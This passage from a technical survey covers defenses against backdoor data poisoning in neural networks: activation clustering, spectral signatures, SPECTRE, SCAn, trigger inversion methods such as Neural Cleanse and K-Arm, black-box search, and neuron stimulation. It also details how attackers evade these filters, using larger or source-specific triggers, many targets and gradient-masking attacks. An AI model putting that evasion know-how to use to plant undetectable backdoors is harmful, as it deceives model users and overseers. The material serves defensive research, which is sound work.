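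A defender can also check a suspicious cluster by eye. Averaging the images in one cluster labelled "speed limit" produced a recognisable stop sign with a note on it. In a cluster of 479 reviews labelled negative, the main topics included the attacker's signature and words such as "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews. The defender can then repair the model by correcting the labels of the poisoned examples and continuing to train on them. For the digit recogniser with 33% poison, this took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset for training from scratch. Test error on clean and triggered digits combined fell from 31–35% per class to 1.6% or less.

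All of these tasks are small, and the lowest poisoning rate was 10% of a label. Poisoning that much of a label can take only a small share of the training set. The 900 patched images that Li and colleagues put in CIFAR-10 are 1.8% of the training set, but if they all come from other classes, they are about 15% of the images labelled with the target class. In a dataset with more classes, the same share of the whole would be an even larger share of one label. Attacks that work with only a few dozen or a few hundred images among thousands of genuine ones are harder for these filters.

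### A direction with too much variance

Clustering depends on the poisoned images forming a compact group. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses a weaker property. When a minority of the images in a class have a different mean activation from the rest, the activations of the whole class vary more in one direction.

Let ε be the fraction of images under one label that are poisoned, and let δ be the vector from the mean activation of the clean images to the mean of the poisoned ones. Suppose both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The mean of the whole class lies a fraction ε of the way along δ. Relative to it, the clean images are centred on −εδ and the poisoned ones on (1 − ε)δ. Each group contributes its own covariance plus the square of its offset, weighted by its share of the class:

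(1 − ε)(Σ + ε²δδᵀ) + ε(Σ + (1 − ε)²δδᵀ) = Σ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

The extra term adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared length of δ to the variance along δ, and nothing to the variance in directions perpendicular to δ.

Take ε = 0.05 and a clean variance of 1 in every direction. A shift of length 10 adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75, so the variance along δ is 5.75 while it is 1 in every perpendicular direction. A singular value decomposition of the centred activations finds the direction of greatest variance, called the top singular vector v, and here v points along δ. The outlier score of an image with activations a is

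τ = ((a − mean) · v)²

A poisoned image lies 9.5 units from the class mean on average and scores about 91, while a clean image scores about 1.25. Discarding the highest-scoring 5% of images would remove almost all the poisoned ones and almost no clean ones.

A shift of length 2 adds only 0.19 to the variance along its direction. Even if the defender knew that direction, the poisoned images would be centred just 1.9 units from the class mean. In a class of 5,000 images with 250 poisoned, and with bell-shaped variation, about 280 clean images would lie farther from the mean than that. The defender is also unlikely to find the direction. With 512 neurons and 5,000 images, a standard result about random matrices implies that the greatest variance in any direction due to chance alone is about (1 + √(512/5,000))² = 1.74, so a true variance of 1.19 would not stand out.

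Tran and colleagues prove that the method works when the squared length of δ is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. Under this condition, some threshold along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean points above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points below it. At ε = 0.05 and σ² = 1, the required shift is √120, or about 11, slightly more than the shift of 10 in the example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it has to cover distributions of any shape. With bell-shaped groups, a shift of 10 is ample. The condition is harder to meet at low poisoning rates, because the required shift grows as 1/√ε and reaches about 24 when 1% of the class is poisoned.

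The defender trains a network, computes the scores separately for each label, removes the top-scoring images and trains again from scratch. For each label, Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender considers possible. If she sets that limit at 250 on CIFAR-10, she discards 375 images for each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in all, of which at most 250 are poisoned. In their experiments, removing the images did not visibly reduce accuracy on clean images, which was roughly 92% to 93% both before and after.

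Their triggers were single pixels and small X or L shapes. In eight reported attacks with 500 patched images added to the 5,000 genuine ones in the target class, the filter left at most seven poisoned images behind. When 250 were added, it left none in four attacks and between 7 and 57 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than one percentage point above the rate at which a network trained on clean data made the same mistake. The 57 missed images came from the weakest backdoor, which worked on 74% of triggered images before the removal and 2% after. Weaker backdoors leave a fainter trace in the activations, but they also need most of their poisoned images to work.

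The same scores computed on raw pixels did not reveal the poison. The signal was visible in the network's activations, though sometimes only modestly stronger than natural variation. Adding patched planes to the bird images raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest for clean birds was 1,116. Clean bird images evidently vary a lot along directions unrelated to any patch.

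### When natural variation hides the signal

The worked example assumed a variance of 1 in every direction, which real activations never have. Suppose that clean images have a variance of 9 along a direction that tracks background brightness and only 0.25 along δ, and that the patch shifts activations by 5 along δ. With ε = 0.05, the poison adds 0.0475 × 25 ≈ 1.19 to the variance along δ, for a total of 1.44. This is still well below 9, so the top singular vector lies along the brightness direction, and the filter discards images with unusually bright or dark backgrounds.

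The shift is still ten standard deviations long, because the standard deviation along δ is 0.5. The SPECTRE method uses this by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that clean images vary equally in every direction. The variance along the background direction becomes 1, and the variance along δ becomes 1.44 / 0.25 ≈ 5.75, the same as in the easy example.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the mixture would give every direction a variance of exactly 1, which would remove the excess variance caused by the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits how much a small group of points can affect the result. The estimator has a guarantee for bell-shaped data, but the number of images it needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions.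 A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and the layer in question has 4,096 activations, so SPECTRE first reduces the activations to a smaller number of dimensions, k.

If k is too small, the reduction may discard the direction that contains the poison, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. Across a range of attacks, k = 20 caught 76.5% of poisoned images on average and k = 100 caught 86.8%, but each caught almost none in some cases. SPECTRE tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score, which raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. Its outlier score is a compromise between distance along the top direction and distance in all directions. With 500 single-pixel images, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 even after whitening, while SPECTRE's score missed none.

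The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 after filtering and retraining. The trigger was a single pixel, and the target class had 5,000 genuine images.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral filter made matters worse because it removed genuine pictures of the target class and left the patched ones, making the patch a relatively stronger clue to the label. The clustering column is somewhat unfair to Chen and colleagues' method, because this version used plain k-means and then removed images at random from one cluster instead of deleting the whole cluster.

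The middle row conflicts with the results of Tran and colleagues, whose filter removed at least 193 of 250 poisoned images in every reported attack. Both sets of experiments used the same dataset and network design. The results most likely differ because they depend heavily on the particular trigger and pair of classes. If so, a success rate from a handful of attacks is a poor predictor of how well the filter will work on the next one.

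Some poisoned images keep a correct-looking label, so a person checking labels would accept them. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in nine settings of this kind, with 62 to 250 poisoned images each. In five of those settings, the plain spectral filter removed one or none.

### When the two groups overlap

A simple patch trigger largely determines the network's activations. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a German road-sign dataset with 200 patched images, 0.5% of the total. Although these images all came from a single class, the resulting backdoor worked on 55% of triggered images across all classes. When the researchers put the trigger on random pictures that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% to the target class. It had learned to classify by the patch regardless of the rest of the picture, and the activations of such images form an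 obvious separate group.

A source-specific backdoor, which responds to the patch only on images of one class, weakens this pattern. The network has to combine the patch with the picture's content, and the triggered images no longer stand apart in a plot of the two main directions of variation, so activation clustering fails. Tang and colleagues set each method to detect 95% of poisoned classes and counted how many clean classes it wrongly flagged.

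| Method | Backdoor | Road signs, clean classes flagged | CIFAR-10, clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Any source class | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | One source class | 77.5% | 21.1% |
| SCAn | Any source class | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | One source class | 0.15% | 0% |

Each model has 42 clean road-sign classes, so a false-alarm rate of 77.5% means about 33 false alarms per model, and a rate of 0.15% means roughly one false alarm for every 16 models.

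SCAn, which Tang and colleagues developed in response, gains its advantage by using information from other classes. It treats each activation vector as the sum of an identity part μ, which is the same for every image in a class, and a variation part, which reflects factors such as pose and lighting and has the same distribution in all classes. It iteratively estimates the covariance S of the variation part from a small set of clean images. SCAn then divides each class into two groups. Like k-means, it alternates between estimating the groups' centres μ₁ and μ₂ and reassigning the images, but it separates the groups along the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), which gives less weight to directions in which ordinary images vary a lot. This serves the same purpose as whitening in SPECTRE.

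A likelihood-ratio test compares the fit of two centres with the fit of one:

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)]

The sum runs over the images in the class, μ is the centre of the whole class and μ_j is the centre of the group that contains the image. J measures how much closer the images lie to their own group's centre than to the class centre, in units of ordinary variation. Two centres fit any class better than one, so J is positive for clean classes too. SCAn therefore compares each class's J with the median over all classes and flags the classes whose J is far higher.

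SCAn can separate the images, so the source-specific backdoor had not made the two groups' activations identical. They overlapped in the directions that activation clustering used but remained distinct in others. A two-dimensional plot in which two groups mix is therefore weak evidence that they can't be separated in the full latent space.

Unlike activation clustering, SCAn needs clean data. Tang and colleagues found that 0.3% of the dataset was enough in one experiment, and that the method still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. An attacker who plants many backdoors at once can make poisoned classes look normal by comparison. With 1% clean data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight or more triggers. But when more than half the classes were targets, the attack became easier to notice because accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of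 photographs, fell from 76.3% to 71.1%.

Results on ImageNet and MegaFace, a face dataset with very many classes, give some evidence about scale. On both, as on the road signs, the target class had a test statistic orders of magnitude above the others. However, there were only four backdoored models per dataset, and the poisoning was heavy, with the attacker's images making up 2% of each training set. For the road signs, that was 800 images, compared with an average of about 950 genuine images per class. The assumption of shared variation is also more natural for faces or signs than for objects as different as fish and dogs. On MegaFace, people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

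The defenders also tested whether an attacker could adapt to SCAn. They ran an automatic search that repeatedly altered the trigger, retrained the network and measured the test statistic. After 10,000 rounds and a month on two processors, the statistic had not fallen meaningfully. However, the search varied only the trigger, and an attacker can also design the poisoned data to suppress latent separability. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that such data can defeat filters that rely on this property. It also confirms that the property holds across a diverse set of earlier attacks.

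Some ordinary patches may not separate cleanly either. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, report that the difference in features can be small for BadNets-style triggers, the oldest kind, so a detector that relies on a prominent backdoor feature can miss them. Cheng and colleagues measured large gaps, but they had triggered images to help choose which neurons to compare, and a detector has to find the relevant features without such images. Xu and colleagues' method disturbs the network's weights to expose the backdoor and does not need the training set. They report a detection rate 9.99% higher on average than that of the best earlier method they compared it with.

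In recent work, Abbasi and colleagues still consider the early spectral and activation filters effective against many patch-style poisons with changed labels, but they find that classical tools struggle when the trigger differs from image to image. They base this judgement on the literature, not on new measurements. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to models that process program code, where every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned. Code differs from images, but the result illustrates why low poisoning rates matter. A shift of 10 adds a variance of 0.99 when 1% of a class is poisoned, compared with 4.75 at 5%, yet the attack may succeed just as often at the lower rate.

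## Searching a finished model for its trigger

A buyer who has only the finished model and some clean images cannot run the trigger through the network, because she doesn't know what it looks like. With trigger inversion, she searches for it by keeping the weights fixed, pasting a trial patch on the clean images and adjusting its pixels until the model gives them all the same chosen label. She repeats the search for each label. If a very small patch is enough for one label but not for the others, the model probably has a backdoor. Pasting that patch on clean images then produces the activations she could not otherwise see.

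### The smallest patch for each label

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, worked out the form of this search that most later methods follow. In a clean model, a patch that turns every picture into class T has to outweigh the features of dogs, ships and frogs alike, so it usually has to be large. In a backdoored model, the attacker's own patch already does this. Let δ_c be the size of the smallest patch that sends images of all other classes to label c, and let |m*| be the size of the attacker's mask. For the target class T,

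δ_T ≤ |m*| ≪ δ_c for every other class c

The left-hand inequality holds whenever the trigger works on every image. The right-hand one rests on the assumptions that the attacker used a small patch and that no clean class is easy to imitate with a small patch.

To estimate δ_c, the defender looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

ℓ(c, f((1 − m)⊙x + m⊙t)) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model, ℓ is the loss −log p_c averaged over the clean images x, and ‖m‖₁, the L1 norm of the mask, is the sum of its entries. The mask for a solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16. The expression inside f is the attacker's formula for pasting a patch, except that each mask entry can take any value between 0 and 1. This lets the defender use the same gradient method as in training, changing m and t in small steps while keeping the weights fixed.

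The weight λ sets the penalty for each pixel the mask covers. If λ were zero, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of class c, and if λ were too high, it would return an empty mask that changes no labels. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that, with each finished patch, the model still assigns the target label to more than 99% of the clean images. Because all the patches then work about equally well, their mask sizes can be compared across labels.

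### Finding the odd label out

The search runs once for each label, so a ten-class model yields ten mask sizes. The defender needs to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sizes are 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 70, 71, 74, 76 and 80. The median is 68. The distances from it are 56, 8, 6, 3, 2, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 6. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is therefore

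56 / (1.4826 × 6) ≈ 6.3

Wang, Yao and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, which in this example means any mask below about 50. They chose the MAD because outliers barely affect it. The ten sizes have a mean of 63.6 and a standard deviation of 18.2, but the smallest mask alone accounts for about 80% of the variance, so it lies only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

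A threshold of 2 is fairly lenient for models with many labels. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, it would flag about 2.3% of clean labels, or 29 out of 1,283. In a face recogniser with 1,283 people, the method flagged the true target class and 23 clean ones. But it flagged no labels in the clean comparison models, so real mask sizes don't follow a bell curve closely.

### What the search recovered

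Wang, Yao and colleagues experimented on six backdoored models. They trained four with the BadNets method, using as the trigger a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers from the creators of the Trojan Attack, who design the trigger to excite chosen neurons as strongly as possible and then retrain the model to link those neurons to the target class, without the original training data. The triggers for these two models, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

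All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. The result was the same when the search used only half of the test images and none of the training images. The method also detected a trigger made of a square of randomly coloured pixels in all four tasks that used BadNets.

The researchers then compared the size of each recovered patch, and its effect on the penultimate layer, with those of the original. The activation columns below give the average activation of the 1% of neurons most relevant to the backdoor, over 1,000 images of each kind. The last column gives the overlap between the top 1% of neurons picked separately for each patch, calculated as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

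| Model | Original mask size | Recovered mask size | Activation, clean images | Activation, recovered patch | Activation, original trigger | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 0.81 |
| German road signs | 16 | 14.7 | 42.9 | 270 | 304 | 0.89 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 137 | 1,004 | 1,172 | 0.58 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 0.78 |
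| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 14.0 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered patch appeared in the same corner as the original and produced 68% to 87% of the original's rise in activation. It was somewhat smaller, since the penalty on mask size removes any pixel that isn't needed to trigger the backdoor. In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered patch appeared elsewhere in the image, was at most a sixth of the original's size and produced less than half of the original's rise. An overlap of 0.1 means the two sets share only about a fifth of their neurons.

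The search therefore finds a patch that works, which may not be the attacker's. A buyer who only has to accept or reject the model can ignore the difference, because every recovered patch succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, but it matters to anyone repairing the model. When the researchers pruned the 30% of penultimate neurons that responded most to the recovered patch, the original trigger stopped working almost completely in the road-sign model, and clean accuracy fell by five points. In the Trojan Attack model with the square, the same pruning cut the recovered patch's success rate to 10.1% but left the original trigger's at 87.3%.

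Retraining worked better. The researchers took a tenth of the clean training data, pasted the recovered patch on a fifth of those images while keeping the correct labels, and trained for one pass. They needed all of the training data for the smaller face dataset. The original trigger then succeeded on at most 6.7% of images in any of the six models. Li and colleagues, who used recovered triggers to correct shifted activations, say that this retraining in effect makes the same correction, but less well, because it tunes millions of weights on too little data.

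The pruning experiment also limits what one can infer from a short list of backdoor neurons. The attack still worked when the researchers set all but the top 1% of neurons to zero, so those neurons were sufficient to run the backdoor. They were not necessary, though, because the backdoor in the road-sign model survived until the researchers had pruned nearly 30% of its neurons.

### Which label to search first

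Searching all 1,283 labels of the face recogniser took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per label, on one graphics processor of the time. A full search of the Trojan Attack models could take up to 17 days. Wang, Yao and colleagues noticed that the ranking of labels by mask size settles after about ten steps, so they stopped most searches early. They finished only those for the 100 most promising labels and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal range. This cut the time for the face recogniser to 1.3 hours and gave almost the same anomaly index, 3.92 compared with 3.91.

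Stopping early is risky if the target class starts slowly. In one model from the TrojAI programme, the mask for the target class stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) deals with this by never permanently discarding a label. K-Arm is named after the problem of a gambler choosing which of K slot machine arms to pull next. Each label is an arm, and each pull is a short burst of optimisation on that label's patch.

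The scheduler scores each label by the current size of its mask and how fast the mask has been shrinking. A label whose mask is large but shrinking fast can still rank highly. As the search goes on, all the masks shrink more slowly, so current size comes to dominate the score. Before each burst, the scheduler draws a random number. If the number is above a threshold ε, the scheduler picks the label with the best score. Otherwise, it picks one at random, so a label that scores poorly early on still gets more chances.

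K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time to scan than Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons, and was slightly more accurate. It saves the most time when there are many labels to ignore.

Another way to narrow the search is to use knowledge of what patches look like. A gradient search often returns scattered pixels, but a sticker is in one piece, so TopoTrigger, also from the TrojAI programme, penalises masks with more separate pieces. It also rewards candidates that differ from earlier ones, so that repeated runs don't keep finding the same patch. A second network, trained on known clean and backdoored models, then uses the candidates' shape, colour and success rate to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Training this network requires a collection of reference models, which Neural Cleanse doesn't need.

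In the programme's contests, how well inversion worked depended heavily on the details of the method. Detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance). In four rounds on image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, one team's inversion methods scored between 0.90 and 0.92, while another team's scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on three of those rounds.

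### Constraining the activations instead of the pixels

Neural Cleanse looks for a small fixed pattern, so it has no way to describe a trigger that warps the image or changes its colours. FeatureRE, the detector that Wang, Mei and colleagues built on their hyperplane claim, puts the main constraint on the activations. It replaces the patch with a small neural network F that rewrites the whole image. Let A be the part of the suspect model up to the last convolutional layer. FeatureRE searches for F together with a mask m over that layer's neurons, under three conditions:

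- F(x) must stay close to x, because an attacker wants triggered images to look ordinary.
- The selected neurons must take nearly the same values on all the rewritten images, as the hyperplane claim predicts.
- The mask may cover only a small share of the layer, 5% by default.

The search then replaces the selected neurons' activations on clean images with their average activations on the rewritten images. If the model then assigns the target label to more than 80% of the clean images, FeatureRE flags it as backdoored. FeatureRE compares each label's result with this fixed threshold rather than with other labels' results, so it doesn't need most labels to be clean.

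Wang, Mei and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with ten clean images per class. Each row of the table covers 20 backdoored and 20 clean models.

| Trigger | K-Arm, backdoors found | FeatureRE, backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20 | 20 |
| Image filter | 0 | 18 |
| Warping | 9 | 18 |
| Different pattern for each image | 2 | 19 |

K-Arm raised no false alarms, and FeatureRE raised one in each row. Searching in activation space therefore brought no benefit for ordinary patches in this test. Its advantage on the other triggers explains most of the gap in average accuracy over six settings, which was 93% for FeatureRE and roughly 70% for K-Arm. FeatureRE's accuracy falls sharply with fewer than ten images per class. Its default settings for the three limits came from tests on known models, though accuracy stayed at 90% or more when the researchers varied them.

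The same group's later paper, *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), argues that earlier searches fail to generalise because each has assumptions about the trigger built in. Its method searches for a transformation of the image as well as a mask and a pattern. After the transformation, which might be a change from pixels to frequencies, the trigger is a simple replacement of values. A defender then doesn't have to choose between searching for patches and searching for filters, but there are more unknowns to solve for.

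### Object detectors

An object detector locates and labels several objects in one photograph. It proposes many overlapping boxes, each with its own class scores, and discards most of them before giving its answer. A backdoor might make it label a stop sign as a speed limit sign without changing the labels of the cars in the same picture. The defender has to search over the victim class, the target class, the position of the patch and the boxes that it should affect. Existing scanners adapted to this task took about 50 hours per model on average, but the TrojAI programme allowed ten minutes.

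ODSCAN narrows the search in stages. It first uses a few clean images to select the pairs of victim and target class that look most vulnerable. For each pair, it places a trial patch near a victim object and runs a few steps of optimisation to push all the boxes towards the target class. It then continues with only the boxes whose confidence in the target class stands out, and repeats this selection as the patch improves. A differentiable function confines the patch to polygons, which rules out patterns spread across the scene but lets the shape change during the search. The whole procedure takes a few hundred seconds.

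Its developers tested it on 594 models from two rounds of the TrojAI contest, 304 clean and 290 backdoored. The models covered four architectures and six kinds of backdoor. Mean accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification and about 0.5 for random guessing.

The polygon rule suits attacks with physical stickers, and the results depend on the attack being of that kind. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), which proposes a competing detector, tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect the whole scene, such as disrupting every class at once or filling the picture with false detections. ODSCAN classified every model as benign, and raising the number of optimisation steps from 30 to 100 made no difference. These attacks have no single pair of victim and target classes to find. Some also used structured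 triggers such as a chessboard, whereas ODSCAN looks for a patch in one solid colour. The tests lie largely outside what ODSCAN was built for, but an attacker can use a chessboard sticker as easily as a plain one.

### Searching with queries alone

All of these methods need the weights to compute gradients, but the customer of a hosted service has only the outputs. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches under this restriction by trial and error. The defender starts with a random patch, changes one thing about it (a pixel's value, the shape or the position), and queries the model with the result.

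The obvious quantity to maximise is the attack success rate (ASR), but a small improvement to a poor patch usually changes no labels and leaves the ASR where it was. The researchers therefore use a smooth substitute. For each image, let d be the probability of the target class minus the highest probability among the other classes. The score of a patch is the average over the images of

1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

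where λ here sets the steepness of the curve. Take λ = 10 and an image for which the target class has a probability of 0.40 and the best rival 0.50. It contributes 0.27 to the score. If a change to the patch moves the two probabilities to 0.44 and 0.47, the contribution rises to 0.43, although the label is still the old one. The method consequently needs the probabilities. A service that returns only labels would not provide the small differences that guide the search.

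A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a patch that no single change will improve. To reduce this risk, DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse patches often at the start and hardly ever towards the end. Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that this procedure reaches the best possible solution given enough steps, but nothing guarantees that the 10,000 steps used in the experiments are enough, so the evidence for the method is its experimental results.

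On models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, DeBackdoor's AUC for patch triggers was 1.0 on three of the four image datasets and 0.9 on handwritten digits. DeBackdoor also did better than all 39 contest entries, including some with access to weights and reference models. The table compares it directly with Neural Cleanse, giving the share of patch backdoors that each method found. False-alarm rates were 5% or lower throughout.

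| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, trigger works on any class | Neural Cleanse, one source class | DeBackdoor, any class | DeBackdoor, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 7% | 100% | 88% |
| German road signs | 100% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 75% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | 83% | 23% | 100% | 100% |

Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for rival methods from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences mean little. But the gap for backdoors with one source class is too large to dismiss for that reason. A detection rate of 7% with a false-alarm rate of 5% is hardly better than flagging models at random.

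The black-box search DeBackdoor does better here than Neural Cleanse, which uses the model's weights, because the two test for different things. DeBackdoor tests whether any patch within a given size limit reaches an ASR of 95%, while Neural Cleanse tests whether one label's patch is much smaller than the rest. In the contest models, the target class's patch often was not much smaller. Black-box access is not itself an advantage, since anyone with the weights can also send queries.

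DeBackdoor still searches only for the kinds of trigger it has templates for. The paper compares the method to antivirus software, which scans for a list of known types of malware. Patches, blended patterns and warping each have their own search space, and the range of settings for warping comes from the paper that introduced that attack. A new kind of trigger could go undetected until somebody adds a template for it.

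### Where the search fails

The most direct way for an attacker to defeat the comparison of masks is to use a larger trigger. In the road-sign recogniser of Wang, Yao and colleagues, the target class stopped standing out once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 people, where clean labels need larger patches, so a larger trigger can still be small by comparison. A person who looks at the photograph can easily notice a sticker of that size.

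When triggers can be large, even a perfect search can find a working patch in a clean model. The contest's digit models had triggers of up to 10 by 10 pixels in 28-by-28 images. A patch that large in the centre can turn one digit into another, so Popovic and colleagues found patches with success rates near 100% in clean models too, which lowered their AUC to 0.9. All their wrong guesses about the target class were the digit 8, which is easy to make out of other digits. Such natural backdoors cause false alarms for every method in this family, and add-on tests such as Ex-Ray try to filter them out.

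A faint trigger spread over the whole image can also have a large mask. At one tenth of full strength, a pattern covering a 32 by 32 image has a mask norm of about 102, larger than the norm for any clean label in the worked example. In figures collected by Popovic and colleagues, Neural Cleanse nevertheless found between 68% and 100% of the blended triggers that work on any class, presumably because the models also responded to some smaller pattern. It found at most 33% of the blended triggers that work on only one source class, and only 13% to 51% of the image filters that work on any class. *BEAGLE* (2023) concludes more generally that an inversion method effective against one attack may fail against another, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know the details of the attack.

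The comparison between labels also fails when too many labels are targets. If the masks of size 60, 62 and 65 in the worked example were also size 12, making four small masks out of ten, the MAD would rise from 6 to 10 and the index of the small masks would fall from 6.3 to 3.8. With a fifth small mask in place of 66, the median would drop to 41 and the index to 0.7. In real models, the method worked with three target labels out of ten for digits, but with only eight out of 43 for road signs. When every road-sign label was a target with its own trigger, the anomaly index did not flag them, though a person looking at the 43 small patches would probably have become suspicious. The search still recovered patches that resembled the originals, and retraining against all of them cut the average ASR to 2.83%.

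Finding a trigger is also harder when the backdoor sends every class to a different one, such as each digit to the next. The triggered images then have no single target label, so the attacker never trained a patch that sends every image to one label. The search can instead use clean images from one source class at a time. Popovic and colleagues did this for warped and noise-based triggers that shift every class, and separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly. FeatureRE, which also searches by pairs of classes, correctly classified 18 of 20 models with a patch that shifts each class to the next.

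When a backdoor is trained to respond only to the exact trigger pattern, a search has little gradient to follow toward it. In object detectors with such backdoors, ODSCAN often recovered patches that worked on only 50% to 70% of images. Ordinary adversarial patches can exceed 50% on clean detectors, so ODSCAN could not tell backdoored detectors from clean ones by success rate alone and also had to compare the confidence of individual boxes. The GRASP attack is designed to make the trigger hard to find by altering how quickly the model's output changes around triggered inputs. Its developers report that it evades gradient-based searches while the trigger keeps working.

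Planting several triggers for one label hinders repair more than detection. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine white squares at different positions in a road-sign recogniser, all leading to the same class. A single search found one of them, which is enough to reject the model. Repairing the model took three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the success rate of all nine triggers below 5%.

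Search time grows with the number of classes or, for backdoors limited to one source class, with its square. DeBackdoor takes about a minute per label for patches on the larger networks, so a model with 43 classes needs about 43 minutes. Each label takes 10,000 steps of 32 images, for a total of nearly 14 million queries, which a hosted service might charge for or refuse. Testing each ordered pair of classes separately means 1,806 searches, or 30 hours. A model with 1,000 classes has 999,000 pairs, which would take a single processor almost two years at the same speed. The searches can run in parallel, and a scheduler like K-Arm's can skip most of the unpromising pairs, but the search is then no longer exhaustive.

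## Testing neurons and weights directly

A search for the patch depends on guesses about the trigger, for example that it is small, stays in one place or looks the same on every image. Whatever the trigger looks like, a backdoored network must contain neurons and weights that make it output the target label when the trigger is present. A defender who has the model file can test these directly, either by setting neurons to values that none of her images would produce or by studying the weights without running the network.

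### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) takes its name, Artificial Brain Stimulation, from the medical practice of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the response. The defender runs a clean image through the network and picks one neuron, then varies its activation while holding every other neuron in that layer at the value the image produced. The defender records the score of each class as the activation changes. In the paper's worked example, raising neuron 4's activation above 1.63 on a clean picture of A changes the predicted label to T.

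Ordinary neurons can also change labels if the defender raises them far enough. On a real picture of T, raising neuron 1 past about 3.35 changes the label to A, and neuron 1 reaches 3 on real pictures of A. ABS therefore uses stimulation only to choose candidates. For each neuron and class, it measures how much stimulation can increase the class's score on each test image from the other classes, and keeps the smallest increase. A backdoor neuron should work on every image, so its smallest increase should still be large. ABS then ranks each neuron by the gap between its largest and second-largest increases across classes. This removes neurons for features that several classes share.

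ABS samples points on each score curve, adding more wherever three neighbouring points don't lie on a line. Liu and colleagues could in principle have calculated the curve exactly, because it consists of straight segments in a network whose non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero. But the number of segments can multiply with each layer, and the exact calculation took hours on a large network.

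For each of the ten best candidates, ABS then tries to build a patch that activates the neuron. The search favours a high activation in the candidate, little change in the other neurons of its layer, and a small mask. This separates backdoor neurons from ordinary ones, because many ordinary neurons respond to the same parts of an image and cannot change independently. In one digit recogniser, stimulation gave an ordinary neuron and a backdoor neuron similar curves. No image in the dataset raised the ordinary neuron above 1.8, where it had no effect on the label, but a patched image raised the backdoor neuron to 10.4. Finally, ABS pastes each finished patch on held-out clean images and measures how many receive the same label.

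Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models across seven architectures and six datasets, using one clean image per class. In most groups of backdoored models, the rebuilt patches worked on 90% to 100% of the held-back images. The lowest rate was 77%, for Gu and colleagues' road-sign detector with a bomb picture as the trigger. The highest rate for any clean model was 80%, in two kinds of CIFAR-10 network. The patch for these networks often resembled antlers and made them classify other animals and vehicles as deer, so ABS had found a natural backdoor.

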